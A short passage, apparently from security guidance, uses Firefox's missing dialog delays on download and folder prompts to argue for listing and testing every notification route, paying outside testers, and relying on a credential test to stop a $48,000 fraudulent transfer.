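Firefox has had this problem more than once. Mozilla's *UI selection timeout missing on download prompts* (2014) describes a missing delay on the dialog for saving files, ten years before a researcher found the same omission on the folder prompt. Testing randomly chosen Firefox dialogs would have suggested that the protection was working well, but attackers and researchers could ignore the dialogs that had the delay and look for one that did not.

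For this reason, leaving a route off the list matters more than running only a few trials. The department should add every new notification channel, file type and dialog to the list before releasing it, and run all five tests on each release. It should also pay someone who did not build the system to look for routes that are not on the list. The researcher who found the fault in the folder prompt reported it through Mozilla's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such faults.

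The credential test protects best against routes nobody has thought of, because a reading session that passes it cannot be used to send the $48,000, no matter how the thief gets the page opened.
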